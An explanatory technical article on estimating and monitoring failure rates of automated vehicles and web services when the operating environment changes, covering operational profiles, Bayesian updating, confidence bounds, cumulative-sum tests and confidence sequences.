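# Predicting failure rates when the operating environment is changing: online monitoring and robust conservative bounds

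## Why a failure rate depends on where and how a system is used

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails in one unit of operation, such as a mile of driving or an hour of running a program. Engineers estimate it from past operation or testing, and operators, insurers and regulators use the estimate to predict how often the system will fail in future. They assume that future operation will resemble the past record. That assumption is often doubtful for automated vehicles, because an operator may move its fleet to another city or expand it from dozens of cars to thousands, winter may come, or traffic may get heavier.

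An operator can respond to a changing environment in two broad ways. It can monitor the system in use and revise the predicted failure rate as evidence comes in, or it can claim from the start only a deliberately pessimistic bound that holds over a stated range of environments. Both approaches use a few definitions and two short formulas.

A failure rate means little unless we know which kind of failure it counts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation (a US research institute), gives rates for human driving in the United States of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The crash rate is more than 170 times the death rate. It also depends on whether unreported crashes are counted. Including an estimate of them raises the rate from 190 to about 382.

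### Conditions, profiles and domains

All of a system's operation can be divided into operating conditions that do not overlap, such as heavy rain in dense city traffic or dry daylight on a motorway. The operational profile is the share of operation that falls in each condition, and a conditional failure rate is the failure rate within a single condition.

The idea of a profile comes from software engineering. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined it as a program's inputs together with their relative frequencies. They allowed a constant failure rate only where both the software and its profile stay unchanged, as with software permanently installed in a computer terminal. They also described how the choice of inputs can change the measured failure rate even when the program and its faults stay the same. Testers who avoid repeating similar cases run into failures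 faster than ordinary users do, and in one example project the rate to expect in operation was half the rate in testing.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of operating conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, lists restrictions on environment, geography, time of day and traffic among the things that can define the domain. Another entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather. At level 5, the highest grade of automation, the domain is unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a specification for classifying operating conditions.

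Regulation now uses the concept. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The draft rules required manufacturers to define the domain, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley.

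The domain lists the conditions in which a system operates, while the profile also gives each condition's share of use. Two fleets of identical cars can stay within the same domain and still have quite different failure rates if one drives most of its miles on suburban roads at midday and the other drives most of its miles downtown at night.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Write $w_i$ for the share of operation in condition $i$ and $q_i$ for the conditional failure rate there. Pick a mile at random. It falls in condition $i$ with probability $w_i$, and given that, the vehicle fails on it with probability $q_i$. Since the conditions do not overlap and together cover all operation, the overall failure rate is

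$$q = \sum_i w_i q_i .$$

The overall rate $q$ is never a property of the vehicle alone, because the shares $w_i$ depend on the environment and on where the operator chooses to drive, and each rate $q_i$ depends on both the vehicle and the condition.

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) illustrates this with five conditions and three profiles. Popov invented the numbers, and the accident rates are far higher than any real fleet could tolerate, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The last row of the table is the weighted sum.

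| Condition | Mean accident rate per mile | Share in Profile 1 | Share in Profile 2 | Share in Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall mean | | 0.0023 | 0.0039 | 0.0030 |

Profiles 1 and 2 differ only in that conditions 1 and 3 have exchanged their shares. That exchange raises the mean accident rate from about 0.0023 to 0.0039 per mile, or from one accident in roughly 430 miles to one in roughly 255, and nothing about the vehicle has changed. Under Profile 1, condition 1 supplies a tenth of the miles and more than a quarter of the expected accidents. Under Profile 2 it supplies about two thirds of them. (Popov's running text swaps the names of these two profiles, so anyone checking the numbers should go by his table.)

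The same table shows how misleading an overall trend can be. Suppose engineers cut the vehicle's failure rate by 30% in each of the five conditions while the operator moves from Profile 1 to Profile 2. The overall rate still rises, from 0.0023 to about 0.0027 (0.7 × 0.0039). The reverse is more dangerous, because an operator who watches only the total sees an improvement when the vehicle has become less safe. If every conditional rate rises by 30% while the fleet moves from Profile 2 to Profile 1, the overall rate falls from 0.0039 to about 0.0030.

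This matters less when the profile is steady. Engineers routinely treat the profile of a nuclear plant or a railway as fixed, and Popov accepts that the average profile of a large, mature fleet of cars may also become steady. Early in deployment, however, a developer may have tested some conditions heavily and others hardly at all. Popov proposes treating both the share of driving in each condition and the failure rate in that condition as uncertain, and updating both as miles accumulate.

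### Three kinds of change

If the shares move from $w_i$ to $w_i'$ and the conditional rates from $q_i$ to $q_i'$, the change in the overall rate splits exactly into two parts:

$$q' - q = \sum_i (w_i' - w_i)\,q_i + \sum_i w_i'\,(q_i' - q_i).$$

The first sum is the effect of a change of mix, in which the profile changes but every conditional failure rate stays the same. For example, a fleet that has worked mostly by day might extend its hours, so that night driving rises from 10% to 40% of its miles while its night-time failure rate is unchanged. Someone who knows the conditional rates and the new shares can calculate the new overall rate without waiting for accidents.

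The second sum is the effect of a condition's failure rate changing while its share of use stays the same. Suppose a city fills with electric scooters. The operator's log still lists 30% of the fleet's miles as "dry daylight in dense city traffic", as it did last year, but each of those miles is now harder to drive. The old data can't reveal this, so somebody has to notice that failures, or events that tend to precede them, have become more frequent.

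A new condition is one with no past operation or testing, such as the first snowfall for a fleet that has only driven in a warm climate. The formula still holds, but $q_i$ for snow is unknown, so some outside argument has to narrow the range of possible values. Without one, a new condition that makes up only 2% of the miles in Popov's example could in principle add anything up to 0.02 accidents per mile, more than eight times the total Profile 1 rate.

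Whether a change in the failure rate counts as a change of mix or a change within a condition depends partly on how finely the operator divides the conditions. Suppose that 90% of the miles driven in rain are in drizzle, with one failure per million miles, and 10% are in downpours, with eleven failures per million miles. The overall rate for rain is two per million. If downpours grow to 30% of the rainy miles in a wetter year, the rate doubles to four. An operator who logs only "rain" sees a change within a condition, while one who logs drizzle and downpours separately sees a change of mix and could have predicted the higher rate. Finer classes are therefore better up to a point, but each class has fewer miles of data, which makes its rate harder to estimate precisely.

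The fleet can also change its own environment. A handful of automated cars in a large city drive among humans who hardly notice them. If they become a sizeable part of the traffic, they will meet each other constantly, and human drivers may learn to cut in front of a car that they expect to yield. A failure rate measured on a small fleet may therefore not hold for a large one. In the terms above, this is mostly change within a condition. Kalra and Paddock suggested that automated vehicles might affect the safety of all road users. For example, some motorcyclists might switch to them, or those who did not switch might die less often. They had no data on this, and the effect could plausibly go either way. Fleets may grow large enough for the question to matter. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cited an International Energy Agency forecast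 of up to three million robotaxis by 2035.

### What a record without failures can support

For the worst kinds of failure the record is often empty, and one has to ask what an empty record is worth. Assume that the vehicle fails on each mile with the same probability $q$, and that what happens on one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving $N$ miles without a failure is then $(1-q)^N$. The larger $q$ is, the smaller this chance. So choose a small probability $\alpha$, say 5%, and find the value of $q$ at which a clean record would be just that unlikely:

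$$(1-q)^N = \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1 - \alpha^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{N}.$$

This value is an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, at confidence $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, if the true rate were any higher, the chance of driving $N$ miles without a failure would be below 5%. Since $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3, the 95% bound after $N$ failure-free miles is about $3/N$.

Kalra and Paddock solved the formula for $N$, the number of miles a developer would need. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $q$ set to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $N$ is about 275 million miles without a single death. They estimated in 2016 that a hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. These are best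 cases, because a single failure raises the requirement.

Kalra and Paddock's benchmark depends on which vehicles it covers and when it is measured. It averages over all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 23 per 100 million miles, some twenty times the overall rate. Excluding motorcycles lowers the benchmark and so raises the required mileage. Kalra and Paddock also called human performance "a moving target", since the death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Against that older rate, about 173 million miles without a death would have been enough.

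The more serious limitation is the single constant $q$. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, pointed out that the RAND model suits an unchanging vehicle under statistically unchanging conditions. Suppose a vehicle has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on motorways and 3 in cities. Its developer drives nine motorway miles for every city mile, so the rate under test is 0.75, well below the human figure of 1.09. The vehicle has about a one in eight chance of completing 275 million test miles without a death, and the developer would then claim, correctly, a rate below 1.09 for that mixture of roads. If the operator then drives it half the time in cities, measured by miles, the rate rises to 1.75, about 60% worse than the human figure. Ten times as much testing on the original mixture of roads would only have measured the 0.75 more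 precisely.

Assuming a constant failure rate has some merit as a first approximation. Zhao and colleagues suggested that a vehicle may have a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a safe stop when its main software goes wrong. If that subsystem determines most of the overall failure rate, the rate might hardly change when the driving software evolves or road conditions shift a little. They did not extend the argument to large changes, such as a move to another country. An earlier study had found steady accident rates for automated vehicles, but they thought this was too little evidence to justify assuming a constant rate.

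### Confidence and degree of belief

The 95% in "95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09" describes the procedure used to reach that claim. It is not the probability that a particular vehicle's rate is below 1.09, because that rate either is below 1.09 or isn't. If many developers each tested a vehicle whose true rate was slightly above 1.09, about one in twenty would complete 275 million miles without a death and falsely claim a rate below 1.09. An upper confidence bound is a value computed by a procedure that yields a number below the true failure rate in at most a stated fraction of such repetitions.

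Calculating a degree of belief about a failure rate requires a different method, Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes belief about the unknown rate before the new evidence. Each possible rate then gains or loses weight according to how probable the evidence would be if that rate were the true one. The result is the posterior, which describes belief after the evidence.

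A small example shows how much classical confidence and Bayesian posterior probability can differ. Suppose a vehicle's death rate is either the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles or a tenth of it, and the vehicle is tested for 275 million miles without a death. The chance of that record is 5% at the human rate and about 74% at the lower rate. If an assessor gave the lower rate a prior probability of 10%, its posterior probability is (0.10 × 0.74) / (0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 62%. A prior of 50% gives 94%, and a prior of 90% gives over 99%. The classical confidence is 95% in all three cases because it doesn't use the prior. All of these figures, classical and Bayesian, refer to the operational profile of the test.

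When failures are very rare, a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior, which is the standard objection to Bayesian claims about safety. Zhao and colleagues added that an assessor seldom has grounds for a complete prior distribution, and that choosing one for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions. They preferred conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The assessor then takes the most pessimistic posterior claim among all the priors that fit that statement.

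## Updating a prediction as the mix of conditions changes

Predicting an overall failure rate from the weighted sum requires the share of driving in each condition and the failure rate in that condition, and nobody knows either exactly. In *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) showed how to estimate both from operating records and update the estimates as new records arrive. They developed the method for web services, which are programs that answer requests over the internet and whose users can change their habits from month to month. Popov later adapted it to automated vehicles, counting miles instead of requests.

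In studies reviewed by Pietrantuono and colleagues, researchers disagreed about whether an inaccurate profile does much harm. Musa reported in 1994 that the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile in 99.4% of the configurations he examined. In the same year, Chen and colleagues found that the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile. Both findings can be right, because the error in the estimate is proportional to the profile error but also depends on how much failure rates differ between conditions. It is zero if all conditions have the same failure rate, and large only if some are much worse than others. A change of mix shifts the true rate in the same way, so tracking the mix is worthwhile where these rates differ widely, as they probably do between an empty motorway and a crowded city street at night.

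### From counts to a prediction

For each condition $i$, the operator logs the number of miles driven, $N_i$, and the number of those miles with a failure, $r_i$.

The assessor updates the profile using only the miles driven in each condition. Belief about the shares is expressed as a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has one parameter $\alpha_i$ for each condition, and its density is proportional to $\prod_i w_i^{\alpha_i - 1}$. The parameters act like miles already driven. If they add up to $A$, the expected share of condition $i$ is $\alpha_i / A$, and a larger $A$ clusters the distribution more tightly around the expected shares. After $N_i$ new miles in condition $i$, $\alpha_i$ becomes $\alpha_i + N_i$.

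Belief about each conditional failure rate $q_i$ is a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to $q_i^{a_i-1}(1-q_i)^{b_i-1}$. Given $q_i$, the probability of $r_i$ failures in $N_i$ miles is proportional to $q_i^{r_i}(1-q_i)^{N_i-r_i}$. Bayesian updating multiplies these two expressions, so the exponents add and the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with parameters $a_i + r_i$ and $b_i + N_i - r_i$. The prior parameters $a_i$ and $b_i$ therefore act like earlier counts of miles with and without a failure.

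It remains to combine the two. For any fixed set of shares, the overall rate is $\sum_i w_i q_i$, and its distribution follows from the separate Beta distributions. Averaging over the Dirichlet distribution then accounts for the uncertainty about the shares. The simplest way to do this on a computer is to draw a set of shares from the Dirichlet distribution and a rate from each Beta distribution, form the weighted sum, and repeat a few hundred thousand times. The collected values approximate the posterior distribution of the overall rate, and the fraction of them above some limit approximates the probability that the true rate exceeds it. The mean needs no sampling. With $N$ the total number of new miles, it is

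$$E[q] = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i + N_i}{A + N}\cdot\frac{a_i + r_i}{a_i + b_i + N_i}.$$

An assessor with no prior knowledge can set every parameter to 1, as Pietrantuono and colleagues suggest, but then the prediction depends on the number of conditions. Suppose the fleet drives $N$ miles without a failure, with many miles $N_i$ in each of $k$ conditions. Each conditional rate then has a mean of about $1/N_i$ and each share is about $N_i/N$, so every condition contributes about $1/N$ and the overall mean is about $k/N$. An assessor who sorts ten million failure-free miles into five conditions would therefore predict about five failures per ten million miles, but would predict about fifty with fifty conditions. This is a reason to use few conditions, or priors supported by some evidence.

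### A clean record that worsens the prediction

When the mix of conditions is steady, the estimated failure probability falls as more requests succeed, as expected. In an example from Pietrantuono and colleagues, the estimate for a web service is 0.00249 after 4,000 requests. It falls to 0.00243 after another 100 requests with nearly the same mix and no failures.

Popov's main vehicle example gives a different result. It uses the five conditions and invented accident rates introduced earlier, with a new and uncertain profile whose prior Dirichlet parameters are 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10. Five identical cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. Together, they drive much more in conditions 1 and 2 than the prior shares suggest.

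| Condition | Expected share before | Mean rate before | Accident-free miles | Expected share after | Mean rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.00664 | 127 | 22.8% | 0.00467 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.00249 | 123 | 22.2% | 0.00216 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.00133 | 109 | 24.8% | 0.00124 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.00200 | 76 | 17.7% | 0.00186 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.00249 | 65 | 12.5% | 0.00215 |
| Overall | | 0.00229 | 500 | | 0.00245 |

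Take condition 1. Its Dirichlet parameter rises from 10 to 137, out of a new total of 600, which gives the share of 22.8%. Its Beta parameters go from 2 and 299 to 2 and 426, so the mean rate falls from 2/301 to 2/428. (Popov's table misprints 426 as 326, though the mean beside it is correct.)

The clean record has lowered the estimated rate in every condition, yet the overall prediction has risen by about 7%. If the mix had not changed, the prediction would have fallen to about 0.00195. The formula given earlier splits the change into two parts: the new mix adds about 0.00077, and the lower conditional rates subtract about 0.00061.

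A model that pools all miles sees only the totals, 500 miles and no accidents. Popov gave the pooled model the same prior distribution for the overall rate, so that the two calculations differ only in whether they sort the miles. The probability that the overall rate is below 0.003 started at 0.82. It rose to 0.91 in the pooled calculation and fell to 0.76 with the miles sorted by condition. (The version of conservative Bayesian inference that Popov tried also pools the miles, and it too became more optimistic.)

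In a pooled calculation every accident-free mile is good news, wherever the car drove it. Popov describes pooling informally as crediting each mile to all conditions at once, but this exaggerates. When failures are rare, the chance of $N$ clean miles is approximately

$$\Big(1-\sum_i w_i q_i\Big)^N \approx \prod_i e^{-N w_i q_i},$$

and the right-hand side is the chance of driving $N w_i$ clean miles in each condition $i$. Pooling therefore spreads the 500 miles over the conditions in roughly the old proportions. It credits condition 1 with about 50 clean miles, although the cars drove 127 there, and it keeps the old mix for the forecast. The resulting mean is about 0.0020, close to what sorted miles and an unchanged mix would give.

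The size and even the direction of the change in Popov's example depend on a choice in the prior, so I would not draw strong conclusions from either.

The five Beta distributions together count for as much as about 4,000 earlier miles, while the Dirichlet distribution counts for only 100, so 500 new miles change the profile a lot and most of the rates very little. If the prior profile had counted for more than about 370 miles, with the same shares, the same failure-free miles would have lowered the prediction. At 4,000 miles, the mean would have fallen to about 0.0020. The predicted failure rate can rightly rise after a failure-free record when cars have moved to harder roads, but only if the move is lasting, and 500 miles are too few to show whether it is.

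Popov also considers two accidents in the same 500 miles, one in condition 1 and one in condition 2. The mean then rises to about 0.0032. Practically all of the increase comes from the change in mix. Under the old mix, the mean would have stayed at 0.00229, since the prior rates already implied 1.6 accidents on those miles.

### One car's roads and the whole fleet's experience

The average profile of a fleet may not describe any of its cars. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes that each car combine its own profile with failure rates estimated from the whole fleet. This is possible because the method updates the profile and the rates separately, so they can come from different data.

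Each car counts its miles and accidents in each condition and periodically sends the counts to the manufacturer. The manufacturer adds up the counts from all cars, updates the conditional failure rates and sends them back. The car then calculates the weighted sum, using a profile built from its own miles. A new car starts with the current fleet-wide rates, and a car that loses its connection can keep using its own counts for a while. Popov estimates that sending a few kilobytes at most once a minute would be enough, which present mobile networks can handle.

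He contrasts this with periodic safety reviews, which many industries hold once a year or less often, and with recalls that cover every vehicle of a type. With a prediction for each car, the manufacturer could warn or stop only those cars whose mix of roads takes them over the limit.

Popov simulated the scheme with the same five cars. Of their 100 miles each, car 1 drove 7 and car 3 drove 45 in condition 1, the worst of the five conditions. He presented the results as curves, and the means below follow from his parameters.

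| Case | Mean rate from the car's own counts | Mean rate from its own profile and fleet-wide rates |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, no accidents in the fleet | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| Car 3, no accidents in the fleet | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| Car 1, after two accidents to car 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 |
| Car 3, after its two accidents | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

In the first two rows, the cars are identical and neither has had an accident, so the difference between their predicted rates comes entirely from where they drive. If the manufacturer had promised a rate below 0.0025, the fleet average of 0.00245 would just meet that promise, but car 3's rate would be too high. Car 1's prediction also rises from 0.0019 to 0.0022 after car 3's two accidents because it uses data from the whole fleet; it would not have changed if it were based only on car 1's own counts.

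But one hundred miles may be only three or four trips, so some of the differences between cars would be due to chance. A manufacturer that acted on such short records would warn some owners because of one unusual week.

Separating the profile from the rates also helps when an operator plans to enter a new region. Popov suggests that, before any automated car arrives, the manufacturer estimate the region's profile from data on human-driven vehicles there and combine it with the existing fleet-wide rates. This works only for conditions in which the fleet has already driven.

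All of these vehicle figures are contrived. Popov looked for real data in crash databases from the United States, Britain and Germany but found none with the detail he needed. The method requires both the number of accidents and the miles driven in each condition to calculate the rates it updates.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The calculations assume that the car classifies the conditions of each mile correctly, and classification errors can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the failure rate is 10 per million miles in snow and 1 per million otherwise, and that 1% of miles are snowy. The car's sensors miss a tenth of the snowy miles and wrongly report snow on 1% of the others. More than half of the miles logged as snowy then had no snow, and the logged failure rate for snow is about 5.3 per million instead of 10. The overall prediction is still correct, at 1.09 per million, because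 the errors in the shares and the errors in the rates cancel. If snow then rises to 30% of miles, the true rate becomes 3.7 per million, but the prediction is only about 2.2, even after the logged profile has fully caught up. Popov acknowledges that misclassified miles would affect the results, including miles outside the operational design domain that the car fails to recognise, and leaves the problem to future work.

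Pietrantuono and colleagues also assume that a change of profile alters only how often each class of request arrives, not which requests arrive within a class. The earlier example of drizzle and downpours breaks this assumption.

The method also assumes that the conditional failure rates are independent, so an accident in one condition does not change the estimates for the others. Yet a single fault, such as poor recognition of cyclists, can cause accidents in several conditions. Popov examined this with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one with a chosen degree of dependence. When he raised the correlation between the five prior rates from zero to 0.9, the standard deviation of the overall rate doubled from about 0.0008 to 0.0016, while the mean stayed at about 0.0023. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence may therefore have a reasonable central estimate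 but understate the chance that the true rate is far above it. Popov considers it premature to build such dependence into the method, because there is no credible way to measure its strength.

The Beta distributions weight every past mile equally, which is right only if each conditional rate stays constant. Suppose ten million miles in one condition produced ten failures, and the rate there then triples. Another million miles will produce about three more failures, which will raise the estimate from 1 per million to about 1.2, while the true rate is 3. Alarms based on recent failures address this problem more directly.

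### How much of the past to keep

The estimated profile is just as slow to change. Suppose a fleet has driven ten million miles, 1% of them in snow, and then drives 100,000 miles with 30% in snow. It has now driven 130,000 of its 10.1 million miles in snow, so the estimated share of snow is about 1.3%. The fleet would need to drive about 9.3 million miles at the new mix before the estimate reached even 15%. The Dirichlet distribution doesn't reveal the problem, because its standard deviation for the snow share is below 0.004 percentage points.

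That false precision arises because the model treats every mile as a separate random draw from one fixed profile. In reality, consecutive miles often share the same conditions, and one snowstorm can cover thousands of them. Popov suggests replacing the random draws with a model of how a car moves from one condition to the next, which would at least represent these stretches of similar miles.

A simpler remedy is to drop old data or give it less weight. With a sliding window, the assessor uses only the most recent miles, say the last million. With discounting, the assessor multiplies the old Dirichlet parameters by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 before adding each new batch, so that $\alpha_i$ becomes $\lambda\alpha_i + N_i$. If each batch is 100,000 miles and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the sum of the parameters settles at the equivalent of one million miles. If the estimated share of snow is then 1% and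 new batches contain 30% snow, the estimate rises to 3.9% after the first batch and passes 15% after seven batches, or 700,000 miles.

Pietrantuono and colleagues choose how much history to use by running several Dirichlet models in parallel, each with a different length of history, and comparing the probability each assigns to the latest batch of requests. The ratio of two such probabilities is a Bayes factor. They use the profile from the model that assigns the highest probability. They also describe a weighted mixture of an old profile and a recent one, but the mixture is no longer a single Dirichlet distribution and is harder to compute. In a simulation with batches of 40 requests and a mild change of profile, the model with the full history took about 130 batches to catch up with the model with no history.

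They then tested the selection method on five real web services for processing text. Each service first received 500 test requests, spread evenly over its input classes. The researchers changed the profile at random and sent 2,500 requests, then changed it again and sent another 2,500. A further 10,000 requests under the last profile gave a close estimate of the true failure probability. They ran the experiment with both a smaller and a larger second change.

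| Source of the estimate | Mean error, smaller change | Mean error, larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| Full history | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Selected history | 0.005 | 0.019 |

On all five services, selecting the history also gave smaller errors than a Kalman filter, a standard engineering technique for tracking a changing quantity. However, its estimates were not always close to the true values. After the larger change, the estimated failure probability for one service was 0.094, while the true probability was 0.029.

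This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers ran each scenario only once, so the results don't show how much the errors would vary between runs. The services also failed on 2% to 29% of requests, producing a dozen or more failures in 500 requests, and no vehicle fit for public roads would fail that often.

The recent mix of conditions may also predict the next one poorly. An estimate based on January and February will overstate the snow in July, and one based on a long window will understate it the following January. When the operator can foresee a change, such as a new season or a planned expansion, they can improve the prediction by putting the expected shares into the weighted sum and checking them against the recent record.

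Forgetting also increases variance. For rare events, the relative standard error of an estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of events. The table continues the snow example and adds a failure that occurs once per million miles.

| Miles kept | Estimated share of snow | Failures expected in those miles | Relative standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
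| All 10.1 million | 1.3% | 10 | about 30% |
| Last 1 million | 3.9% | 1 | about 100% |
| Last 100,000 | 30% | 0.1 | over 300% |

The shortest window, 100,000 miles, contains enough snowy miles to estimate the new share of snow at once, but it usually contains no failures. It therefore makes sense to discard old data quickly when estimating the profile and slowly when estimating the failure rates, and Pietrantuono and colleagues apply their selection of histories only to the profile. The operator then relies on old failure data, which will be misleading if a condition has itself become more dangerous.

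## Detecting that failures have become more frequent

Counts of the miles a fleet drives in each condition don't show how often it fails there. To notice a change within a condition, as in the earlier example of the electric scooters, the operator has to watch for failures, or for events that happen more often and tend to precede them. It is difficult to decide how many extra failures are too many to attribute to chance.

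### Repeated checks and false alarms

If we recompute a confidence interval for the failure rate every week and raise an alarm once its lower end is above the old rate, the chance of having raised a false alarm grows with each check. With a 95% lower bound, a single check gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A second check, once the data have doubled, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 8%. If the checks never stop, the chance approaches 100%, because the observed average will eventually differ from the true one by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

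Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of zeros and ones and computed a lower bound on the mean that should be wrong 10% of the time. The error rate was as intended when they checked each sequence once, at a size fixed in advance, but when they rechecked as the data came in, the share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

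One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, with 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on, for a total of 10%. But the tenth check then gets only about 0.01%, so only an extreme result would raise an alarm. In the simulations, bounds corrected this way did not tighten as data accumulated. A more even division worked better, but it still wasted information because it ignored the overlap in data between successive checks.

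### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose that failures occur at a known rate of $r$ per mile and that the operator wants to notice if the rate doubles. When failures are rare and independent, their number in $m$ miles follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of $n$ failures is $e^{-rm}(rm)^n/n!$. Divide the probability of the observed record at the doubled rate by its probability at the old rate, and most of the terms cancel:

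$$\frac{e^{-2rm}(2rm)^n}{e^{-rm}(rm)^n} = 2^n e^{-rm}, \qquad\text{with logarithm}\qquad n\ln 2 - rm .$$

Each failure adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the logarithm, and each mile subtracts $r$. After years of good driving the total would be far below zero, and a recent rise in failures would have to make up the whole deficit before anyone noticed it. The cumulative-sum test prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero. After each short stretch of $m$ miles with $n$ failures, the operator updates the sum $W$ to

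$$W_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; W_{\text{old}} + n\ln 2 - rm)$$

and raises an alarm when $W$ reaches a threshold $h$.

If the fleet drives in several conditions, the operator can replace $rm$ with $\sum_i r_i m_i$, the number of failures expected from the miles driven in each condition. A move to harder roads then raises the expected number of failures as well as the actual number, so it doesn't cause an alarm as long as the conditional rates $r_i$ are right.

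With $h = \ln 1000$, or about 6.9, an alarm means that the failures since some earlier moment are at least 1,000 times as probable at the doubled rate as at the old one. False alarms are then rare. While the rate is still $r$, the quantity $e^W - W$ grows by $r(1-\ln 2)$ per mile on average. It starts at 1 and exceeds 993 at an alarm, so the average distance to a false alarm is at least $992/(0.307r)$, or about $3{,}200/r$ miles, in which the system would fail about 3,200 times at its normal rate.

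Once the rate has doubled, $W$ gains $2r\ln 2$ per mile from failures and loses $r$, a net gain of about $0.386r$, so it reaches the threshold after about $6.9/(0.386r)$, or $18/r$, miles. An exact calculation, which allows for the floor at zero and the size of the last jump, gives between $15/r$ and $17/r$ miles if $W$ is at zero when the change occurs. In $18/r$ miles the system fails about 36 times, compared with 18 at the old rate.

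### The delay when failures are rare

For an increase by any factor $\rho$, a test designed for that factor has an average delay of about

$$\frac{h}{r\,(\rho\ln\rho - \rho + 1)} .$$

The table applies this with $h = \ln 1000$. Its rates, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, are the older US human-driver figures from the RAND report, used only as illustrations.

| Increase in the rate | Average delay in miles | At the injury rate | At the death rate |
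|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $64/r$ | 83 million | 5.9 billion |
| 2 times | $18/r$ | 23 million | 1.6 billion |
| 3 times | $5.3/r$ | 7 million | 490 million |
| 5 times | $1.7/r$ | 2.2 million | 160 million |

The RAND report's example fleet of a hundred vehicles drives about 22 million miles a year. It would need just over a year to detect a doubling of the injury rate and about 75 years to detect a doubling of the death rate. A larger fleet would detect a doubling sooner, but with no fewer casualties. A doubling causes about 18 extra failures before the alarm, regardless of the fleet's size or how rare the failure is.

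Lowering the threshold to $\ln 100$ shortens the delay in detecting a doubled failure rate by a third, to about $12/r$ miles, but makes false alarms roughly ten times as frequent. They could then come as often as every $310/r$ miles. When the old rate and the size of the increase are both known, the cumulative-sum test is essentially optimal among tests with the same frequency of false alarms, so a different test would not help much.

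In practice, neither the old rate nor the new one is known exactly. A test designed to detect a doubling is poor at detecting smaller increases, because $W$ still tends to fall if the rate rises by less than about 44%. The change may also affect only one condition. If that condition makes up a tenth of the miles and has its own test, the fleet must drive about $180/r$ miles in total to detect a doubling there, where $r$ is that condition's old rate. If the old rate is estimated from only ten failures, its standard error is about 30%. If the true rate was 50% above the estimate all along, the test will eventually raise an alarm even though nothing has changed.

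### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals constructed so that the probability that any of them ever excludes the true value is at most $\delta$. The operator can therefore look at the data after every mile and the guarantee still holds.

One way to construct such a sequence is to treat the test as a series of bets, as Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) do in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the system fails on trial $i$ and 0 if not, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable failure rate. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the rate is higher than $\varepsilon$. After $t$ trials the gambler has

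$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where the size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier trials and must be small enough that $M_t$ never becomes negative. If the failure rate is at or below $\varepsilon$, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. A gambler who stops on reaching $1/\delta$ has an expected wealth of at least $1/\delta$ times the probability of getting there. That probability can therefore be at most $\delta$, however long the betting goes on.

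With an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$ of 10%, a constant $\lambda$ of 2 and $\delta$ of 5%, each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8 and each success multiplies it by 0.8. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $1/\delta = 20$. If the true failure rate is 10% or less, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most 5%. If the true rate is 30%, the alarm goes off after about 20 trials on average. To obtain a lower confidence bound on the failure rate, the operator runs such bets against many possible values of $\varepsilon$ and takes the lowest value for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached $1/\delta$.

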